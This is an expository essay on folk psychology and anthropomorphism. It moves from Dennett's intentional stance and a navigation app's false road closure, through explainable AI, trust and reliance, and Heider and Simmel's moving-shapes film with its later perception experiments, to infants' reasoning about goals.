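# Why people see beliefs and intentions in machines, and how this shapes the way they take machine explanations

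## Explaining behaviour by beliefs and aims

People explain what other people do by what they believe and want. Someone takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. People explain machines this way too. On 10 March 2026, Google Maps showed part of the A3, a motorway near the German city of Wiesbaden, as closed for more than half a day, although it was open. According to the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*, many drivers left the motorway to find another route, and the effect on the city's streets was greatest at rush hour. A driver stuck there could say that the app thought the road was closed, and any listener would understand. Journalists also write this way. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reported a similar false closure on the Scottish A9 and recalled a case from February 2020, when a German artist "tricked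 the app into thinking there was a traffic jam" by reporting a location from 99 phones.

Such remarks draw on folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings. *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) lists several other names for it, including commonsense psychology and belief-desire psychology. On a mainstream view in analytic philosophy, it works rather like a scientific theory, in that people infer hidden states from visible behaviour and use rough laws about those states to predict what will happen next. Mental-state attribution means describing or treating something as having a belief, desire, intention or feeling. The driver who says that the app "thinks" attributes a mental state to it in this sense, whether or not she would say, if asked, that it has a mind.

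Anthropomorphism covers more than attributing beliefs and aims. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, in *On seeing human* (2007), describe it as a tendency to give nonhuman agents humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions. This tendency belongs to people, but it is easily confused with a feature of the machine. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, keep the word "humanlikeness" for features designed to mimic a person, such as eyes or a face. They imagine a robot with humanlike eyes that moves away when someone walks up to it. One onlooker concludes that it is frightened, while another sees the same robot make the same movement and concludes that it is politely making room. People also anthropomorphise things that have no humanlike design. Viewers of a film by the psychologists Fritz Heider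 and Marianne Simmel, for example, ascribed intentions to plain geometric shapes.

### Three ways to predict a machine

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's influential account, people talk about a machine as if it had beliefs because this is often the best way to predict what it will do. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a person playing chess against a computer might work out the computer's next move, and he described three strategies, which he called stances.

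A player taking the physical stance would predict the machine's reply from the laws of nature and the machine's physical state, tracing the electrical effects of her move through the circuits. This would work in principle, but Dennett called it "a pointless and herculean labor". People do use the physical stance for simpler predictions, as when a cook knows what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. They also fall back on it when something breaks, or to predict that an unplugged chess computer will not reply.

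The design stance relies on what a thing is for and ignores what it is made of. A player who had the program in front of her could work out the computer's reply by following the instructions step by step, provided that the machine was working properly. Most people take this stance towards most devices. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. They assume that the clock does what its makers meant it to do, and their prediction fails when it doesn't. To predict how the clock will behave when full of liquid helium, they have to go back to physics.

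In the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as a rational opponent. She assumes it has the goal of winning and information about the position on the board, so she works out the best move and expects the computer to make it. Dennett thought that even in 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, and that a human player's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human opponent.

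A thermostat's behaviour can also be explained by beliefs and aims, though the result sounds faintly absurd. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Bennett writes that the thermostat noticed that the room had dropped below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and believed that closing a switch would warm it, so at noon it closed the switch. Every part of that explanation has a counterpart in the device. But an engineer can understand a thermostat completely without it, and Dennett wrote that for everyone else, the talk of wanting and thinking is a handy and mostly harmless crutch. Such talk has become hard to do without when explaining the chess computer.

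### Dennett's procedure

Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a thing first decides to treat it as a rational agent. They next work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have on the same grounds. Finally, they predict that it will act to further those desires based on those beliefs.

The procedure depends mostly on the word "ought" and doesn't require looking inside the system. Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. This rule attributes too many beliefs, since people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs, which need a separate explanation. That explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool rightly believes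 that he seems to see one and that he is sitting in a bar a yard away from the stool. The artist's traffic jam is similar, in that the 99 phones were real and only the cars were missing.

The predictor uses a similar rule to attribute desires. She assumes that people want survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then whatever they believe to be the best means to those ends. She infers a machine's desires from its purpose. In both cases she starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward when she has to.

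To apply this procedure to the navigation app, a driver starts by assuming that the app acts sensibly. It has a map and a stream of traffic reports, so it ought to "know" which roads are open. Its purpose is to get drivers to their destinations quickly, so it ought to "want" the fastest route. She can then predict that if the app "believes" the A3 is closed, it will send drivers off at the exit before the closure. She can make this prediction without knowing how route-finding software works, and she will usually be right.

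Dennett also described what people do when such a prediction fails. They usually suppose first that the agent lacked some piece of information (he must not have heard, he must not know English) or weighed its goals differently, and they question its rationality as a whole only when these explanations don't work. This is usually wise with people, but it could be misleading with a machine. Someone who attributes an odd output to information she does not have, or to an aim she has not thought of, may go on treating a broken system as a sensible one.

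### What the stance buys and what it leaves out

The case for the intentional stance is that it predicts a great deal from little information and little calculation. Dennett illustrates this with an imagined contest between a person and a Martian who can predict everything from physics. Both hear Mrs Gardner take a telephone call from her husband, who is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The person predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating the path of every vehicle on the route, including one that the husband has to brake to avoid. A Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires would be unable to explain how the person predicted this without those calculations.

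The intentional stance is useful even when it cannot predict exactly what will happen. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. A player who takes the intentional stance may not know which of these her opponent will choose, but she can ignore the rest.

One objection to explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires is that it is too easy. Dennett concedes that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He excludes the lectern because everybody already knew it would stay put, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power. The test for an app or a robot is likewise whether attributing beliefs and desires to it lets anyone predict something they could not have predicted as easily otherwise.

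Dennett called the stance "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it carries over only rationality, perception and action from human life. A chess player can expect the computer to protect its queen without supposing that losing the queen would make it sad. Whether such a computer really has beliefs is a separate dispute, and in 1971 Dennett thought the answer made no difference to the player's calculation.

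The intentional stance leaves out the mechanism. Dennett warned that predictions made from it are precarious because they assume the design is as good as it could be, and that only the physical stance allows anyone to predict a malfunction. The driver near Wiesbaden could use the app's supposed beliefs and aims to predict the detour, but not to recognise that the closure was false. Dennett advised choosing the stance to suit the job: the intentional stance for playing against a computer, the design stance for redesigning it, and the physical stance for repairing it. But a person deciding whether to accept a machine's output is partly in the position of a repairman, because she needs to know whether the machine is working.

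### How a machine reached an output, and whether the output is right

Explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable, has had to distinguish two things that the word "explanation" covers. Tim Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), defines a justification as something that explains why a decision is good, without necessarily aiming to describe how the system actually made it. An explanation in the narrower sense describes how the system arrived at its output.

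An explanation can accurately describe how a system reached a decision without giving a good reason for it, and the reverse is also possible. If the app had displayed "A3 closed ahead" next to the detour, the message could have been an accurate account of how the software arrived at that route, but it would have been no reason to leave the motorway, because the road was open. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) describes a self-driving car whose explanation for stopping for a pedestrian is that stopping is lawful and safe. That is an excellent reason to stop, but it doesn't explain to the passenger how the car turned its input into that decision.

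The intentional stance makes it hard to separate explaining an act from justifying it. Anyone who uses Dennett's procedure works out what a thing will do by asking what it would be sensible for it to do, so explaining the act also makes it seem sensible. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) warns that explanation and justification very often diverge in explainable AI, and points to programs that "explain" a model's prediction without any access to the model beyond that one prediction. The paper asks instead for faithful explanations, which correctly describe the process that produced the output. It also objects to choosing explanations because users find them intuitive. A picture that highlights the parts of an object that a person would look at can persuade users that the model uses those parts too, whether or not it does.

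A justification can persuade people to use a system without helping them understand it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, gives the example of a system whose stated justification is that it is based on input from the best physicians in the country. This may persuade a hospital to adopt the system, but it doesn't help a doctor see where the system is strong and where it is weak.

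A system's track record is often a better reason to accept its output, and no explanation of a single decision contains that record. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses "justification" for the question of whether it is defensible to use a model at all, for everyone it affects, and treats the model's reliability as the first thing to establish. For the navigation app, this would mean asking how many of the closures it reports are real, which a driver cannot tell from one red line on a map.

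### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on its output. The two often go together, but a driver who distrusts a navigation app may still follow it because she is late and knows no other route, and a driver who trusts it may ignore it when she already knows the way home.

Researchers measure belief in a machine's mental capacities, trust in it and reliance on it in different ways. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what people believe about language models, the systems trained to produce text that are behind current chatbots. They randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch no video or one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions and were modelled on Dennett's physical, design and intentional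 stances. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired, and rated their trust in the outputs on a seven-point scale. To study reliance, the researchers needed a second experiment, in which 604 people used a model's answers to look up facts. The machine and tool videos influenced attitudes such as trust but did not shift people's beliefs about the models' mental capacities, which is a reason not to treat trust and such beliefs as the same thing.

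Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and overtrust is the attitude that goes with it. Appropriate reliance is accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By this definition, the drivers who left the A3 overrelied on Google Maps. Their choice was still reasonable, because the app is usually right about closures and they had little else to go on at the exit.

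Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100. A person who accepts every output will be right 80 times and will overrely 20 times. An explanation improves her decisions if it leads her to reject some of those 20 wrong outputs without rejecting as many of the correct ones. If she already accepts nearly everything, an explanation that only makes her more willing to accept can help her only a little, however satisfying she finds it. So a study that reports only that people trusted a system more, or followed it more often, has not shown that the explanation helped them.

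### Two kinds of machine explanation

Most experiments on this subject use one of two kinds of system. The older kind gives a decision and shows which parts of the input counted towards it. A program that assesses loan applications might refuse one and list income and past debts with a score for each, and a program that classifies photographs might highlight the region that mattered most. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, produce such scores. LIME builds a simple approximation of the model's behaviour around a single case, while SHAP divides the output into contributions from each feature. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) accepts that these methods help people understand an output, but adds that a feature's contribution is not by itself a legal or ethical justification. For example, a high score for past debts does not show that the debts should have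 counted so heavily in the refusal.

The other kind is a language model that explains itself in sentences. When a user asks why it gave an answer, it writes a fluent paragraph of reasons, much as a person would. According to *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), a true account of how the model produced the answer would have to refer to its training data, its parameters or the internal activity involved. The model's explanation is more text of the same sort as the answer, and it may be correct or incorrect but appears insightful either way.

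A paragraph of reasons resembles what a person would say about her own decision much more than a list of scores does, so it encourages readers to apply the whole of folk psychology to whatever wrote it. Some think readers should do this. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the intentional stance is the best available way to explain what language models do, even though Dennett's other two stances also apply to them. If that is right, a reader who treats a model's stated reasons as a guide to its beliefs and aims may predict its behaviour rather well. But the habit may also mislead her, because she may mistake a plausible reason for a description of the process that produced the answer, and accept an answer she would otherwise have checked.

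## How moving shapes come to look like agents

Dennett's procedure predicts a machine's behavior from what the machine is for and what information it has. A cardboard triangle has no purpose and no information, yet people who watch one move on a screen readily say what it wants. This is why researchers have used moving shapes for decades. A triangle has no face or voice, so whatever makes it look like an agent must come from its movement, its surroundings, or the person watching.

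Most of this work goes back to an experiment at Smith College in Massachusetts, reported in Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). Earlier researchers had mostly shown people faces or gestures, cut off from any situation, and checked whether they read the emotions correctly. Heider and Simmel instead showed people a situation without any faces. They wanted to know which features of the display made viewers see behaviour in it, just as researchers who study how people see movement ask which features produce the impression of movement. They did not test whether the viewers were mistaken, though some later writers have called what viewers saw an illusion.

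### The film and its three audiences

The film lasts about two and a half minutes. Heider and Simmel cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard, laid them on a lit glass plate and photographed them, moving them slightly between exposures. The only other thing in the picture is a rectangle, which they called the house, with a section that opens and closes like a door.

The large triangle goes into the house and closes the door. The small triangle and the disc appear. The large triangle comes out and fights the small one, and during the fight the disc slips into the house. The large triangle follows it in, shuts the door and chases it around inside, until the small triangle opens the door and the disc gets out. They close the door on the large triangle, which at first cannot open it. When it does, it chases them twice around the house. The small triangle and the disc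 leave the picture, and the large triangle hits the walls until they break.

The film is hard to describe without words like "chases" and "fights". Heider and Simmel used such words in their own list of scenes because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to understand.

Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to their viewers, who were all undergraduate women. They told one group of 34 only to "write down what happened in the picture". Of these, 33 described the actions of living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, who turns up with another man. The men fight, the couple escapes, and the first man is so blinded by rage that he cannot open his own door. The one exception wrote about triangles entering and leaving a rectangle, but even she called the large triangle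 "he" near the end.

The best-known numbers come from a different group of 36 women. Heider and Simmel told them beforehand to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, then asked them ten questions, such as "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" and "Why did the two triangles fight?" Of the 36, 35 (97%) called the large triangle aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar. Seventeen (47%) called the small triangle brave or defiant, and 27 (75%) called the disc fearful, meek or dependent. UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer* (2025), a page for a psychology class, lists the 97% among the "1944 Descriptions" but leaves out the instruction to see persons.

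Because of that instruction, the 97% shows that people who set out to see persons agree closely about what the persons are like, not that nearly everyone spontaneously sees a bully in a triangle. The figure for spontaneous attribution is the 33 out of 34, which counts everyone who saw living beings, whatever character they gave them.

The instructed viewers all reported a fight and put the small triangle and the disc on the same side, but they agreed less about why things happened. Half thought two men were fighting over a woman, while 11 attributed the fight to the large triangle's personality. One of those 11 saw a witch trying to catch children, and another viewer saw an angry mother whose children had come home late. Viewers called the large triangle a bully even when they thought the other two had teased it. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the way it fights, since it keeps hitting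 the small triangle until the small triangle is pinned against the wall. They also thought the large triangle looked strong more because it won than because it was big.

A last group of 44 saw the film backwards and answered four of the questions. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories had little in common. One wrote about a prisoner and his would-be killers, another about parents quarrelling over a child, and a third about Man, Woman and Evil in a struggle with Fate. The shapes and their paths were the same, so the order of events must have been a large part of why the forward film looked like one particular story.

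### Who started the movement

To explain these results, Heider and Simmel looked at which shape viewers thought had caused a movement. They examined four patterns of movement in the film.

In the fight, the large triangle rushes at the small one and stops on contact, and at that moment the small one starts moving in the same direction. Viewers see this as a blow struck by the shape that moved first. When the film runs backwards, the small triangle moves up to the large one, which then moves off, so viewers see the small triangle hit the large one.

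When a triangle opens the door, the two move together and stay in contact, so viewers cannot tell from the order of events which is moving the other. Yet every viewer saw the triangle moving the door, whether the film ran forward or backward. Reversing the film only turned pushing the door shut into pulling it open. Heider and Simmel explained this by the rest of the film, where the door never moves unless a shape is touching it, while the shapes move about by themselves all the time. They argued that viewers would have seen the door push the triangle if the film had shown the door moving alone and the triangle never doing so, but they did not make such a film.

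Two shapes may also move one behind the other without touching. A viewer who takes the rear shape as the source of the movement sees it chasing, while one who takes the front shape as the source sees it leading. Heider and Simmel compared this to watching two animals run through high grass, where we see a dog behind a rabbit as chasing it but a small rabbit behind a big one as following it. In the forward film, nearly everyone saw the large triangle chase the others around the house, since it had already beaten one of them in a fight. In the reversed film, the small triangle and the disc are behind, and only 13 viewers explicitly described the scene. Four wrote that the pair chased the large triangle, which they had described as, for example, a coward or someone who had done wrong. Five wrote that the large triangle led the pair, and one took it for a businessman showing his house. These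 numbers are very small, but they fit the idea that viewers interpret an ambiguous movement to match the characters they already have in mind.

Inside the house, the large triangle and the disc take turns moving, without touching. The triangle rushes towards the disc several times, and each time the disc darts to another corner just before the triangle arrives. Here too the shape that moves first looks like the origin of the movement, and 33 of the 36 instructed viewers wrote that the disc was avoiding the triangle or was afraid of it. When the film ran backwards, only four viewers interpreted this scene, and three of them saw the disc as the origin. One of those three thought the disc was trying to drive the triangle out of the house.

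A viewer who knows which shape started a movement may still not know why. A disc would take the same path into a house whether it was hiding, looking for something or obeying an order. In the group with no special instructions, 14 viewers explained why the disc went in. Eleven said it was hiding or running for shelter, two said the large triangle pushed it in, and one said it did not want to be with the large triangle. Heider and Simmel concluded that viewers inferred the motive from the fight going on at the same time.

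Viewers can even infer a motive from something that happens later. When the large triangle enters the house after the fight, all nine viewers who described this wrote that it was going after the disc. Heider and Simmel thought the viewers probably got this from the next scene, in which the triangle chases the disc around inside. They compared motives to distant landmarks seen from a moving train, which turn a series of changing views into one landscape.

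These explanations are hypotheses, which Heider and Simmel called tentative and based on impressions from watching the film. They changed only the film's direction, and reversing a film changes the order of every event at once. To find out which features matter, researchers have to vary them one at a time.

### New films and new measures

Later researchers first needed to find out whether the result depended on this one film or on having viewers describe it in their own words. *“Apparent Behavior” Revisited* (1973) kept the film but had viewers rate how active, powerful and good the shapes seemed. The ratings supported the original findings.

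Many researchers were still using Heider and Simmel's black-and-white film 75 years after it came out. For *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, researchers made 32 new colour animations of various social plots and asked 66 people to write down what happened in them. These viewers also described the shapes in social terms without prompting, though how much they did so varied widely between people and between animations. The effect is therefore not unique to Heider and Simmel's film. But because the researchers designed every animation to tell a social story, the experiment does not show how often people see agents in movement that nobody has designed to look social.

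The psychologists Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres (1999) replaced each solid figure with a group of small shapes that moved together, and found that viewers could still see a whole group as having a goal.

In 1946, the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte published experiments on how people see one thing cause another, using two simple events. Kominsky (2022) describes them in *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*. In "launching", an object moves up to a stationary one and stops, and the other immediately moves off in the same direction. In "entraining", the two stay in contact and move on together. Michotte held that people directly see the first object make the second one move.

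These are almost exactly the movements that Heider and Simmel's viewers described as hitting someone and pushing a door. But Michotte's launching looks like one billiard ball striking another, which people can make sense of without supposing that the first ball is angry. The contact looks much the same in both cases, so viewers presumably see a punch rather than a collision because of the rest of Heider and Simmel's film, in which the triangle moves by itself and keeps coming back.

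In *Perceptual causality and animacy* (2000), the psychologists Brian Scholl and Patrice Tremoulet brought this research together with research on animacy, the impression that something is alive. They argued that people see causality and animacy in much the same way. A single moving dot can be enough to look alive, particularly if it suddenly changes speed and direction. Nearby objects matter too. In *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, Tremoulet and Feldman added a stationary dot and varied its position relative to the moving dot's path. This let them study the effect of the surroundings separately from that of the movement, which Heider and Simmel could not do with a finished film.

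### Wolves, sheep and wolfpacks

A person who writes that a triangle "chases" a disc may see a chase, or may be using the most convenient word. Tao Gao, Brian Scholl and their colleagues avoided this problem by giving viewers a task they could get wrong. Several discs move around a screen. One, the "wolf", pursues another, the "sheep", while the rest move at random, and the viewer has to detect the chase. In other versions, such as the one in *Chasing vs. Stalking* (2011), the viewer steers the sheep. If she can find the wolf or escape from it, she must have detected something that is really on the screen.

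The researchers can then make the chase gradually harder to see. Gao and colleagues used the term "chasing subtlety" for the angle by which the wolf may stray from a straight line to the sheep at each step. At 0 degrees the wolf always heads directly for the sheep, at 90 degrees it can move sideways, and above 90 degrees it sometimes moves away. This angle strongly affects how well people detect a chase. People also detect a chase better when the shapes visibly face a direction. They escape from the wolf more successfully when the shapes are darts than when they are discs.

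The direction shapes face can even make viewers see a chase where there is none. When several darts move at random but keep pointing at a moving disc, they look like a pack hunting it. Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl (2010) called this the wolfpack effect. People who steer the disc tend to avoid the darts that point at it. If the darts stay at right angles to the disc instead, viewers correctly see them drifting at random.

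A blog post by Bownds (2017), *Our spatial memory is driven by perceived animacy of simple shapes*, describes another study, in which Benjamin van Buren and Scholl used these displays in a matching game. Players clicked on panels to reveal short animations and find matching pairs. In four experiments, they remembered the locations of the wolfpack animations better than those of control animations with similar basic visual features. The game didn't require players to think about hunting, so the impression of a chase affects memory as well as what people say.

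A shape that moves like an agent can stop looking like one when it is attached to a larger object. *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy* (van Buren, Gao and Scholl, 2016) tested whether vision assumes that living things are rarely attached to larger lifeless ones. Viewers looked for a "wolf" disc chasing a "sheep" disc among distractors. In some displays, thin lines joined the wolf and the sheep to other discs, making each the end of a longer object. People became much worse at detecting the chase, even though the discs could follow the same paths as before. This can still fit with Bloom and Veres's finding that a group can look purposeful, because viewers may see a flock whose members move together as one thing, unlike the end of a stick.

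Finding a chase also takes effort. In visual search experiments, the search slope is the extra time people need for each object added to the screen. It is close to zero for something that "pops out", like one red dot among green ones. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* compared looking for a chase with looking for objects of identical colour, and the slopes for the chase were twice as large. Viewers had to check the objects a few at a time. This is not surprising, since there are 20 ways to choose a wolf and a sheep from 5 objects, and 90 ways from 10.

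People also differ in how direct a chase has to be before they see one. In *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026) showed people six-second animations of two discs, one of which pursued the other at one of seven levels of directness. Directness was (180 − *s*)/180, where *s* is the chasing subtlety in degrees, so a perfectly direct chase scored 1. Participants rated each animation on a continuous scale from "moving independently" to "chasing", 12 times at each level. For about 90% of them, an S-shaped curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line, with ratings that stayed low, climbed steeply and then levelled off as directness increased. The curves differed slightly from person to person, and each person's curve was much the same when the researchers retested people about ten weeks later.

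In another task, both discs wandered and then charged at each other, and participants rated whether they were playing or fighting. The ratings rose steadily with the speed of the charge, and a straight line fitted them better for about 90% of people. So viewers' judgment of whether two discs are interacting seems to change rather abruptly, while their judgment of the kind of interaction changes gradually.

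Like Heider and Simmel's group of 36, these participants were told how to interpret the moving shapes. The researchers said that each dot traced the path of a child in a public park, so that everyone would treat the dots as alive. In pilot experiments without the story, people who described the animations freely still reported roughly the intended impressions. Because of the story, the ratings measure how movement affects the kind of interaction people see between dots they already take to be alive, and are weaker evidence about what makes a dot look alive.

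### Perception or judgement

Researchers disagree about whether viewers literally see the shapes chase and flee. On one view, viewers see the small triangle fleeing just as they see that a ball is red. On the other, they see only shapes, colours and movements, and very quickly judge that the triangle is fleeing.

Heider and Simmel's results fit either view. They called their subject "perception", but a footnote defines the word to cover every cognitive process that follows a stimulus. The viewers also wrote their answers after seeing the film twice, so they had time to think.

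Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. *Seeing causes*, a philosophical discussion of Michotte's kind of case, compares Scholl with the philosopher Peter Strawson, who held that we can observe force when a boulder rolls down a mountain and flattens a hut. Both think that people can see causes, but Strawson starts from how people describe what they see, while Scholl starts from what information vision delivers. Written stories about triangles are good evidence of how people describe what they see, but rather poor evidence of what information vision delivers.

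Supporters of the perceptual view often point out that the impression is immediate and effortless. The philosopher Grace Helton shares their conclusion but thinks this argument fails. In *Visually Perceiving the Intentions of Others* (2018), she gives the example of a puzzle: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Most people immediately think "100 minutes", though the right answer is 5. They reach the wrong answer without effort or any feeling of having worked it out, yet it is plainly a thought. The idea that the triangle is fleeing could be a thought of the same kind.

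Scholl and Gao rely more on how closely the impression follows small details of the display, whatever the viewer knows or intends. The experiments with darts, lines and chasing subtlety support them, because viewers know equally little about all the discs and yet a small change in an angle makes a chase appear or vanish. This is good evidence that the impression isn't just storytelling, but weaker evidence that it isn't a quick judgement, because a judgement would also depend on what the display looked like. The avoidance and memory results have a similar weakness. People may remember a panel better because they found it interesting, and that interest could come from something they thought about it.

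Helton argues that the impression cannot be revised. A typical viewer knows that the shapes in the film are not alive but still sees them flee, as do researchers who have watched the film many times. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and still do after the viewer has measured them. Ordinary thoughts can change in response to contrary evidence, even if they often don't. Helton concludes that the impression of fleeing belongs with the illusion rather than with ordinary thoughts.

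Helton argues that fleeing includes an intention to get away. A jogger who doesn't notice a squirrel scampering after her moves away from it but does not flee from it. Helton concludes that anyone who sees a shape fleeing sees it as intending to escape, just as anyone who sees a square sees a closed figure. An opponent could reply that viewers see only a shape keeping out of another's way, and that they add the intention by describing this as fleeing.

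The claim that the impression cannot be revised is also open to doubt. Helton infers it partly from the fact that viewers do not report the impression fading, but viewers who only have to describe a film have little reason to mention a change like that. Helton also grants that a wrong answer to a puzzle, such as "100 minutes", can go on seeming right after a person has learned that it is wrong. Some thoughts therefore survive contrary evidence too, and it is hard to say how much more resistant an impression must be to count as something seen. Another objection is that people who grew up with cartoons and video games have learned to play along with animations. However, Varrier and colleagues note that people across cultures see chases and fights in moving shapes, which makes it less likely that cartoons are the whole explanation.

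Age also makes a difference. In *Children's Perception of Animacy*, children aged 5 to 9 described moving shapes, and the nine-year-olds used significantly more phrases suited to living things than the five-year-olds did. The older children may have seen more chases, or they may only have been better at describing them. The ratings in the experiment with the seven levels of directness are open to the same doubt, and Varrier and colleagues accept that such reports may come from vision, judgement or both.

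The most plausible answer differs for different parts of the description. Helton claims only that people can see the immediate aims involved in activities like chasing, fleeing and hiding. One can accept this without holding that viewers see a triangle as a jealous man whose girlfriend has arrived with someone else. Heider and Simmel's viewers agreed almost completely about the fight and much less about its cause, as one would expect if the film's movements showed the fight but viewers had to supply the cause themselves.

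In *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, Gao, Baker and colleagues (2024) combine the two views in a model of how people detect a chase. One process scans the whole display at once for movements that look directed at a goal. A second process, limited by attention and memory, selects candidates and works out what they intend. This would explain why a chase takes effort to find but can seem obvious once found.

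Tang, Xu and colleagues point out that a dog on a leash moves erratically when it chases a cat, yet people easily see what it is after. In the laboratory, however, a chase is harder to see when the chasing shape has a line attached to it or follows a crooked path. The researchers propose that viewers infer whether something is alive, and that these laboratory results are special cases of that inference. If so, people see even a simple chase by working out what the chaser is trying to do and what is holding it back.

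## How observers work out an agent's aims and beliefs

An observer who sees a moving shape as an agent must still infer its goals from its actions. Infants seem to do this before their first birthday. Psychologists have since expressed this reasoning as a formula and compared its results with adults' judgements.

### The ball that jumps

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) used habituation in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. In this method, researchers show an infant the same event repeatedly until she loses interest, then change something and time how long she looks. Infants tend to look longer at what they did not expect.

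Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reviews this experiment and those that followed. In the animation, a ball approaches a second ball by jumping over an obstacle between them. Once the infants were used to this, the researchers removed the obstacle and showed the ball making the same jump in one event and going straight to the second ball in another. The jump was the more familiar movement, yet infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at it, as if they had expected the ball to take the direct route now that it could.

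A control group first watched a ball jump while the obstacle stood behind it, so the jump served no purpose. These infants then saw the same two events as the others, but their looking times did not show the same pattern. Psychologists disagree about what looking times measure, and Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, note that some attribute them to perceptual preferences. But a simple preference for jumps would have affected both groups equally, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

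In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), Gergely and Csibra explain the result by the principle of rational action: infants assume that an action serves to bring about a goal by the most efficient means available. The principle links an action, a goal and the physical obstacles, so anyone who knows two of these can work out the third. In the first experiment, infants knew the goal and could see that the way was clear, and they expected a new action.

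Csibra describes two further experiments in which 12-month-olds inferred the other missing parts. In one, a large ball chased a small ball, which slipped between two barriers. The gap was too narrow for the large ball, so it went around and chased the small ball off the screen. The infants never saw it catch the small ball. When the researchers widened the gap, infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. When they showed the end of the chase, in which the small ball stopped, infants looked longer if the large ball went past it. In *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, Wagner and Carey also found that infants can work out the rational ending of such a movement.

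In the other experiment, a screen hid whatever the ball was jumping over. When the researchers removed the screen, infants looked longer at an empty space than at an obstacle. Infants had a reason to expect an obstacle only if they assumed the ball would not jump unnecessarily, since it could physically have jumped over empty space.

Infants apply the same standard to people. In a study that Csibra recounts, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most later copied her if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders, presumably because their own hands were free.

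### Goals without minds

None of this shows that infants attribute desires or beliefs to the ball. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) opens with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side." Only the second mentions a desire. The 1995 paper described infants as taking Dennett's intentional stance, but Gergely and Csibra came to prefer the term "teleological stance", which involves goals and obstacles but no mental states.

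Csibra argues that both answers predict the same behaviour as long as the agent knows what is in front of it. A ball that jumps when it believes there is an obstacle will then jump exactly when there is one. Beliefs and desires become useful when an observer learns about them separately. If we know that a man opening a bottle of wine dislikes wine, we can guess that he means to offer it to somebody. The infant experiments gave no such separate information about the agent's beliefs or desires. Liu (2021) still considered it an open question whether infants have a coherent theory of what other people want, see and cause.

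Researchers also disagree about what starts infants looking for a goal. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999) tested the popular idea that they do so only for things that move by themselves. With cues of self-movement removed, infants still expected efficient action at 9 months, though not at 6. Csibra accepts that 12-month-olds attribute goals more readily to a thing that starts moving by itself, but such movement isn't necessary. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* argues against a narrower view, that infants of 6 and 9 months see goals only in highly familiar actions such as grasping. On the wider view, infants still look for cues, such as an agent reaching the same end by different routes.

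### Planning in reverse

By the age of five, according to Liu and Spelke (2016), children assume that people plan their actions to get the most benefit for the least cost. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this assumption into a calculation. An agent that plans starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer can run this process in reverse, asking of each possible goal how likely an agent with that goal would be to act as this one did. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of each goal:

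P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The term on the left is the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the action, and P(goal), the prior, is its probability beforehand. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two terms on the right for each goal she is considering, then scales the results to add up to 1.

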